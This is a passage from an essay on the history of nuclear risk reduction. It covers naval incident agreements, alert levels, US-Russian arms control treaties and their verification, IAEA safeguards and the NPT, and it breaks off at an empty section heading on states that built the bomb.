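The hotline did not change how the two navies behaved at sea, which caused many dangerous encounters. Soviet and American ships bumped each other, and planes practised attacks on ships whose crews could not be sure the attacks were only practice. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after several close passes of an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks that year, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It banned simulated attacks, required ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and set up an annual meeting where each navy could raise complaints.

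The usual evidence of success is the report by Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. He took the figures from an article by a retired admiral, and they are hard to reconcile with those in a book by the naval historian David Winkler. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of the book, reports some 250 encounters from 1945 to 1972 and more than 300 since then. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after, with Chinese encounters included only in the later figure. The two sets of figures must measure different things. Relations were also improving in 1972, which would have reduced incidents anyway.

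The navies' behavior when relations were bad is better evidence. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war, without a serious incident between them. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet ships and aircraft repeatedly harassed the USS *Harlan County*, and some American officials wanted to postpone the annual meeting. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon lawyer persuaded them to complain at the meeting instead, and it went ahead in Moscow without the usual social events.

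John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped practices the Americans had raised with them, and that his own navy had changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers. That autumn, Soviet ships interfered with the search for the airliner's wreckage. Washington protested under the agreement, and the American fleet commander recalled that the interference stopped, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016).

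The agreement probably worked because naval officers on both sides disliked being rammed and could settle complaints privately with people who understood ships. It did not end the harassment, and Russian jets made very low passes over American destroyers in 2016 and 2017. Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China, partly because most of the harassment there comes from coastguard and fishing vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

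Two other agreements dealt with false signals. One, the accidents agreement of 1971, requires each side to tell the other at once about warning-system detections that could create a risk of nuclear war. The November 1979 alarm clearly called for such a notice, but the published exchange begins five days later, when Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained through his ambassador after reading about the alarm in the news. In its reply, the United States called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

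The 1971 agreement also required notice of missile tests, but only those that would fly beyond national territory toward the other side. In 1988 the two governments extended this to every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine ballistic missile, with at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and target area. This would have covered the Soviet training launch of March 1980. It is hard to count the false alarms these notices have prevented, because officers who expect a launch don't raise an alarm. Russia still valued the arrangement enough in 2023 to say it would keep giving notice, even as it suspended the New START treaty.

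The 1988 agreement did not cover the Norwegian rocket, and the loss of the launch notice showed that a warning has to reach the officers watching the screens. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share early-warning data. In 2000 Clinton and Putin signed a plan for a permanent joint centre in Moscow, where a Russian officer could ask an American in the same room about an unexpected rocket. Russian and American officers had already worked together in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000, in case the date change caused computer faults. The Moscow centre never opened, because negotiators could not agree on taxes and legal liability, and then relations between the two countries worsened.

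### Fewer weapons ready to go

Lower alert acts on the last steps before a mistaken war. After the Palomares accident in 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end airborne alert because missiles and better warning had made it less necessary. Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a smaller number of flights going until the Thule crash. Ending the flights meant fewer armed bombers that might crash or alarm Soviet radar crews. It also made SAC rely more on launching bombers quickly from the ground, which is why a false warning from a faulty chip could send crews running to their planes in 1980.

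Since the United States took its bombers off alert in September 1991, no American crews have waited beside loaded planes for a signal to start their engines. Gorbachev announced matching Soviet measures within days, but both countries kept many land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing to put some bombers back on continuous alert, citing the growth of China's arsenal.

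Supporters of high alert argue that missiles in silos are easy targets, so an enemy might be tempted to attack if it expected to destroy them on the ground. They say that being able to launch the missiles before they are hit removes this temptation. They add that lowering alert could backfire in a crisis, because both sides would rush to raise it again and each might interpret the other's preparations as an attack. Like Huessy in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, they also reject the idea that the missiles are on a hair trigger, since only the president can order a launch.

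Critics reply that American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy the attacker, so a president gains little by launching the silo missiles based on a few minutes of data. This argument is persuasive for the United States but less so for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles and has had weaker satellite warning. The point about crises applies to both countries, and if either lowered its alert level, it would need to make any return to high alert gradual and visible.

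In the 1980s the Soviet Union found another way to ease the pressure to launch quickly, a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If nuclear explosions had occurred and the leadership could not be reached, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Leaders who trusted the system had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, but Blair worried that it gave so much control to a few people and machines.

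That worry has returned with AI. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The pledges are not binding, and as of late 2026 outsiders have no way to check them. They also cover only the decision, not the warning data behind it. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, humans already had control, and the errors were in the data. Officers caught those errors by comparing independent sources, which would be harder if software had already combined the sources into one answer.

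## Did arms control treaties reduce the danger?

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to the latest update of *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of that 83 percent fall came in the 1990s, when the Cold War ended, American and Russian presidents scrapped thousands of weapons on their own initiative, and both countries carried out their most ambitious arms control treaty. So the totals alone can't show how much the treaties contributed.

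The total number of warheads is now falling very slowly. About 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025.

### What each treaty limited

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | Ended |
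|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own sensors | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Froze the number of launchers for long-range land and submarine missiles | Satellites | 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites per country, later one, with 100 interceptors each | Satellites | 2002 |
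| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, 1987 | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, data exchange, on-site inspection | 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers per side | The same, plus data from test flights | 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side | Much the same, with fewer inspections | 2026 |

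Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but their negotiators couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, which can look like earthquakes from a distance. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The two countries banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

The ban measurably reduced fallout. Testing had nearly doubled the radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere, and the level began to fall in the mid-1960s, even though France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban had only a small effect on weapons, because testing continued underground. Over the whole Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more than twice as many tests underground as in the atmosphere. A 1996 treaty against all tests has never entered into force,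 but since the 1990s only North Korea has openly tested. That restraint is under strain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, report that President Trump spoke in October 2025 of resuming tests and that his State Department later accused China of conducting very small tests.

SALT I had a large gap because it froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. Engineers had just learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. American Minuteman III missiles carried three, and the largest Soviet missile could carry ten. The number of warheads worldwide kept rising for another 14 years.

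The ABM treaty, signed on the same day, limited missile defences on the argument that they can make war more likely. A country that expected to shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike would have less reason to fear retaliation. The rival would then build more missiles to get through. Both governments hoped that leaving themselves open to attack would remove a reason to strike first and a reason to build more missiles.

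### How inspectors counted warheads

Arms control depends on each side being able to catch the other cheating. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from those satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

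Satellites can't show what is inside a building or under a missile's nose cone, so the INF treaty allowed on-site inspections. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years. They measured the containers that left it and could X-ray them. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Utah. Other teams watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

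The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy missiles but not their warheads, which each side could remove first. The United States did not finish dismantling its roughly 400 W84 warheads, made for the cruise missile the treaty banned, until the 2020s. No treaty has required either country to destroy warheads while the other's inspectors watched.

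New START went further than INF in counting warheads on missiles still in service. It had four layers:

1. Twice a year, each government handed over a list of its long-range missiles and bombers, with their locations and a separate identifying number for each.
2. Between lists, it notified the other side when one of them moved, entered service or left it.
3. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice.
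4. Each side agreed to leave the other's satellites unobstructed, so that it could compare the lists with what it saw from above.

In an inspection of a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose, with covers over the warheads to protect design secrets, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. The inspectors could also use radiation detectors on any object the hosts said was not nuclear.

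Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but they could make up to ten such visits a year, and the hosts didn't know which missile they would choose. If a country had secretly added warheads to a third of its missiles, its chance of passing ten random checks would have been (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2 percent. If it had cheated on only one missile in 20, the chance would have been 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Inspectors were therefore likely to detect cheating on a scale that would matter in a war, but could easily miss a few extra warheads.

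Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications under New START by the time Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

The American stockpile offers the best evidence, because the government has declassified its size for most years. It held 21,392 warheads in 1990 and 10,979 in 1994. START I entered into force that December, and the United States and Russia finished its cuts in 2001, when the American stockpile was 10,526. So the stockpile fell by almost half before the treaty took effect and by about 4 percent while the two countries carried it out. It halved again between 2003 and 2009, mostly because of a decision by President George W. Bush that no treaty required.

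The first drop came largely from the presidential initiatives of 1991. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that he would scrap all American short-range nuclear weapons launched from the ground and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. He worried that the Soviet Union might lose control of its own nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later. START I, by comparison, took nine years to negotiate and three more to enter into force.

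That comparison is a bit unfair to START I, which limited deployed weapons and let each side store the warheads it removed from missiles. The initiatives also depended partly on the treaty. Bush signed START I eight weeks before his announcement, and one of his steps was to immediately take the missiles due for elimination under the treaty off alert. He probably would not have done that without knowing that the largest Soviet missiles were due for cuts too.

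Because the initiatives had no inspections, nobody outside Russia knows how fully Moscow kept its promises. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called the Russian advantage in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. But planners tend to overestimate arsenals they can't count, and the large growth in those weapons that the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not happened, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

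New START probably did more to stop Russia from adding warheads than to make it remove any. In the first exchange of data, in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit of 1,550 that it had until 2018 to meet. The United States declared 1,800 and had to cut. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, was 1,549, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Russia also appears to load some missiles with fewer warheads than they can carry to comply with the treaty.

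### Agreements between enemies

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only when it is hardly needed, because hostile governments won't accept limits that matter. A good deal of evidence fits his argument. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Senate did not ratify SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Russia made its return to New START conditional on the US ending its support for Ukraine, and that China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

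The theory is too strong, though, because governments have also agreed to limits and carried out inspections when relations were bad. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon signed SALT I and the ABM treaty in Moscow while American planes were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. New START inspections continued for years after Russia annexed Crimea. Bad relations make treaties weaker and harder to reach, but governments have sometimes wanted limits most soon after a frightening crisis.

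Defenders of treaties make the more modest claim that limits and inspections let each side plan for the arsenal its rival has instead of the worst one it can imagine. A missile programme takes a decade or more, so planners have to guess far ahead. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had fewer than 25. This supports the idea that ignorance inflates estimates, but gives less support to the idea that better information leads countries to build less, because the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles long after it knew the truth.

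The later evidence, from New START, is stronger. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia both planned their current generation of weapons assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. Their new submarines and missiles are expensive, and they would have found it harder to stop at those numbers without yearly proof that the other side was stopping too. This is an inference, though a reasonable one, because nobody can observe the arsenals they would have built without the treaty.

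### Fewer warheads and the chance of war

A country that cuts its arsenal to a fifth of its size, and handles the remaining warheads the same way, should expect about a fifth as many accidents and chances of theft. The risk of a war begun by mistake depends much more on how many weapons are ready to launch. About 2,100 still are, and a single president could order a launch in response to a false warning whatever the size of the stockpile.

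The damage from a nuclear war doesn't fall in proportion to the number of warheads. In 1968 the Pentagon estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy 77 percent, because the first few hundred would already have hit nearly everything worth hitting. The 2,100 warheads now on high alert amount to about four for every American and Russian city of more than 100,000 people. Cutting stockpiles from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 would still have reduced the fallout and smoke reaching the countries around the targets.

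The kind of weapon may affect the chance of war more than the number of weapons. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker uses two to destroy ten, and striking first looks attractive in a crisis. If each carries only one, the attacker uses up more warheads than it destroys. Partly for this reason, all 400 deployed American land-based missiles now carry a single warhead, though about half could carry three.

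A treaty that cuts arsenals could also backfire if it left so few weapons that an enemy hoped to destroy them all. This risk is small at present levels because many of the warheads are on submarines that an enemy can't find.

### What happened when the treaties ended

The ABM treaty ended in June 2002, after President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States was withdrawing to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, a follow-on treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. No inspections ended as a result. Warhead numbers kept falling for years, although many critics had predicted an arms race. Russia's response came in 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons designed to get around American defences, including the nuclear-powered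 cruise missile Burevestnik. Russia says it flew one 14,000 km in October 2025, though Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably several years from deployment.

The INF treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had stopped on schedule in 2001, so the United States was relying on intelligence it was reluctant to publish. A class of weapon that had disappeared from both arsenals has since returned. Within three weeks of the treaty's end, the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Russia has since fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, at Ukraine with conventional warheads and has deployed it in Belarus.

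New START's verification measures broke down before the treaty expired. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation. Russia stopped sending the lists and notifications the treaty required, and the United States then stopped sending its own. Both governments said they would respect the treaty's limits. The State Department judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded them during 2024, but such a small excess is hard to prove even with inspectors.

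In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year, without inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and he let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), which defends that decision, quotes his statement calling the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". The charge of violation is fair when applied to Russia's refusal to allow inspections and share data, but much weaker for warhead numbers, since the State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits.

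A better argument for refusing the offer was that a promise without inspections binds the United States more tightly than Russia, because Congress and the press would expose an American breach. Such a promise also lacks agreed definitions. Discussing a reported handshake deal to respect the limits for six months, Lewis pointed out on the Arms Control Wonk podcast that without a treaty each side can decide for itself what counts as a deployed strategic weapon (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). On the other hand, accepting the offer would have carried little risk, because the United States could have withdrawn as soon as it saw Russia adding warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned senators two days before the treaty expired that Russia might be able to add warheads faster than the United States could.

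The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Either country could also load hundreds more onto bombers within days or weeks. Doing so would bring back the danger of bomber fires like the one at Grand Forks in 1980.

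So far there is little public sign that either has done this. Russia's foreign minister promised in February to keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The US Air Force still plans to replace its 450 missile silos one for one, as Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. Congress has set aside $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy closed under New START, but Howard (2026) still counted 20 working tubes per submarine, out of the original 24, in the October 2026 article *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*. This isn't strong evidence of restraint, because satellites can't see extra warheads inside a missile and the official counts have stopped.

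Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned that ending the limits would weaken the case for restraint elsewhere. China was already expanding its arsenal, which had about 620 warheads in January 2026, so the expiry can't have started that expansion, but it may make it harder to stop. China refuses to join talks on reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the US and Russia, but the Trump administration wants any new treaty to address China's growth.

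The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". It repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 and have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

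When Reagan and Gorbachev made their statement, their negotiators were already meeting in Geneva, and the INF treaty was ready two years later. No such talks were under way in November 2026. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with the United States and China together, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

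## Why did so few states build the bomb?

Arms control treaties limited the weapons of states that already had them. Other interventions aimed to keep the number of nuclear states small, and that number has stayed well below what officials once feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

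Part of the gap may come from a bad forecast. Carl Robichaud, in an essay for *Asterisk* magazine (2023), reports that Kennedy relied on a secret study by Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might have weapons by 1973. Only China and Israel did. India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them in 1989. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built any. Half the countries on the list eventually built a bomb, but McNamara was much further off about the many others he expected to follow as bombs became cheaper. Forecasters at the time mostly asked which countries could build a bomb and gave little thought to which ones would want to.

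### The plan of 1946

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last at most three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, with a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, published a plan largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

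The Acheson-Lilienthal report found "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspectors, as quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. The same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would itself run the dangerous activities, such as mining and enriching uranium. If any country then built its own enrichment plant, the plant alone would prove the violation. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the authority was also supposed to do leading research, because an organisation that only policed might not recognise a new threat.

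Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. The Soviet delegate abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, within the four years that Bush and Conant had estimated.

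Baruch's opposition to the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme.

### Sharing reactors

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. His programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the IAEA. It also made research reactors, training and technical papers available to dozens of governments, some of which were considering building bombs.

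Civilian nuclear aid helped India make a nuclear explosive. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on a promise of peaceful use that no inspector checked. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful.

Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, warned in the 1970s that nuclear energy offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth, disputes this in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He agrees that civilian programmes make a country more able to build a bomb, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, since a country that runs its power grid on imported fuel can lose that fuel. These effects depend on outside monitoring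 and on suppliers being willing to cut off a customer, neither of which was reliable in the 1950s and 1960s.

### What the treaty exchanged

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, worried the United States and the Soviet Union enough that they worked together on a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear states, and they promise not to help others get weapons. The other members promise not to acquire weapons and accept IAEA inspection. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

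Many governments found the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, as did France and China at first. After India's test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that would not ratify the treaty. Membership grew from 46 to 91 by 1975 and is now 191.

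### How inspectors keep count

Safeguards work much like a bank audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the books against the stock. For each site and period, the calculation is

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The IAEA judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb. It also sets a target time for detecting a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

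| Material | Significant quantity | Aim is to detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a power reactor, because inspectors can count fuel assemblies, seal them and leave a camera running. It is much harder at a plant that handles powders and liquids. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement alone could not rule out a slow theft, so the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking at such plants.

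Until the 1990s the bigger weakness was that inspectors checked only what a government had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on secret enrichment in other buildings at the site and elsewhere. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Iraq had about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium and might have been less than a year from a test. That uranium was imported research reactor fuel that the IAEA knew about, not the product of the secret plants, and Iraq's quickest route to a bomb was to seize it.

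The IAEA's board responded by affirming that inspectors should verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state also reports on activities such as mining uranium and making the centrifuges that enrich it. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of undeclared material. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states had brought it into force by 2023.

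Inspectors have caught cheating with the newer methods. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more times than it had admitted. But inspectors largely missed a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in 2002, before the IAEA began documenting the programme in detail. Inspectors have been better at following up a lead than at finding a hidden site on their own.

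### Did the treaty hold anyone back?

Treaty members have sought nuclear weapons much less often than other states, but this is weak evidence that the treaty works, because states that don't want the bomb may be more likely to join. Researchers call this the selection problem. If 20 of 100 countries wanted the bomb and only the other 80 joined, no member would seek one even if the treaty had no effect.

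Selection bias has misled people about other agreements. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Jana von Stein (2005) re-examined an International Monetary Fund currency rule whose signatories seemed to comply because they had signed. After using a statistical model to account for unobserved reasons for signing, she found that the commitment itself had little effect. Her result is not direct evidence about the NPT, but it shows how large the bias can be.

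CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 earlier statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Countries that don't want nuclear weapons may be more likely to join the treaty, and the paper describes the most careful attempt to account for this, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016. They used what is known about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

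Matching can correct only for factors that researchers can measure, and governments try to hide the most important one, how much they want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but this one might well be. Selection could also make the treaty look weaker than it is, because some countries joined under pressure while still interested in weapons. There are very few weapons programmes to study, and historians disagree about when several of them began. A sixfold effect is probably too high, but an effect of zero would be surprising, because some members began working towards a bomb and stopped after being caught.

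### Threats, promises and export rules

The treaty has no penalties of its own. Inspectors can only report a violation, and other governments decide whether to punish it.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries from starting weapons programmes, even though sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat credible, which gave countries that depended on American trade and protection a strong reason not to start. The countries that started anyway, such as North Korea, had the least to lose. Because of this selection effect, the sanctions that Washington actually imposed usually failed.

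Miller tested this on data for countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and on a new list of American sanctions, and he examined Taiwan and South Korea in detail. States that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue weapons after the policy began, and in his 2014 thesis he attributed most of the worldwide decline in new programmes to the threat of sanctions. The pattern fits his argument well, but it is hard to isolate the effect of that threat because the treaty grew rapidly and new export rules appeared in the same few years, and both also put the most pressure on countries with American ties.

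Miller also uses Pakistan as a case in which a threat could halt a programme. If the threat did halt Pakistan's programme, the halt was brief. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and resumed aid, and Pakistan had the means to build a bomb by the late 1980s. Sanctions also work only if a country can escape them by behaving well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warned in 2019 that the United States had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they limited their programmes.

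A security guarantee from the United States gives a country less need for its own nuclear weapons, and the country could lose that protection by building them. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) credits American persuasion and pressure with helping to stop West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union also restrained its allies. But a guarantee is not enough on its own, since Britain and France both built bombs as members of NATO. The effect is also hard to measure, because guarantees tend to go to countries in danger, which are the most likely to want weapons.

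Anderson and colleagues argue that American influence is shrinking. By one index of national power, the American share fell from 15 to 13 percent between 1989 and 2016, while China's rose from 11 to 23 percent. Of the 33 reactors that foreign suppliers had begun building since 2000, the United States supplied four, while China and Russia supplied 19. Countries that dislike American conditions can often buy elsewhere. In 2023 the United States offered South Korea closer consultation on nuclear planning in return for a renewed promise not to build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States now has to offer more to persuade countries not to build them.

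Export controls make a bomb slower and more expensive to build. In 1974 supplier countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group then set wider voluntary guidelines. Abdul Qadeer Khan still equipped Pakistan's enrichment programme and later supplied the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, before American and British intelligence broke up his network. Robichaud's view that the rules worked surprisingly well against Khan is therefore generous, although Libya bought much of a centrifuge plant from him and never got it running. Controls seem to have worked best against countries that lacked the engineers to make up for a missing part.

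Finally, most countries may not have wanted the bomb. It costs a lot, frightens the neighbours and is of little use in the disputes most governments have. Robichaud considers this the main reason there are only nine nuclear states. I agree, at least for the large majority that never had a serious programme, but the interventions also affected how much states wanted a bomb. Mexico had less reason to want one once all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean had agreed to do without, and trust in American protection made it easier for a Japanese government to reject the idea as repugnant.

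### Taiwan's two attempts

Low demand cannot explain why Taiwan never built a bomb. It faced a hostile China that had just tested one, and in the late 1960s its military began a secret weapons effort. Signing the NPT in 1968 did not stop Taiwan from starting that effort.

In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to India's. It also needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, but American diplomats blocked its attempts to buy one in Europe. Taiwan began to build a small reprocessing capability of its own. IAEA inspections continued even after Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971, and by 1976 American officials suspected secret reprocessing.

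The United States had a great deal of leverage over Taiwan, which relied on it for weapons and protection and was counting on American reactors and fuel for much of its electricity. Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop all reprocessing, and in 1977 the United States made it dismantle equipment and temporarily shut down the reactor.

Taiwan resumed work on the bomb in the 1980s, after the United States had ended their defence treaty in order to recognise China. This time a senior official in the programme, Chang Hsien-yi, informed the CIA before leaving for the United States in January 1988. The United States then pressured Taiwan into closing the reactor permanently.

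No single explanation covers Taiwan's case. Export controls slowed its weapons work, inspectors and a spy exposed it, and the United States twice ended it by threatening to withdraw support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the American demands easier to justify, because the work broke a promise Taiwan had made. Taiwan's second attempt suggests that a state pressured to stop will still want a bomb if it lacks a convincing security guarantee. Jacob (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Restraint*, a thesis on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, similarly finds that sanctions sometimes played an important part, either by depriving a programme of resources or by changing the reasons for having one.

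### The four that got through

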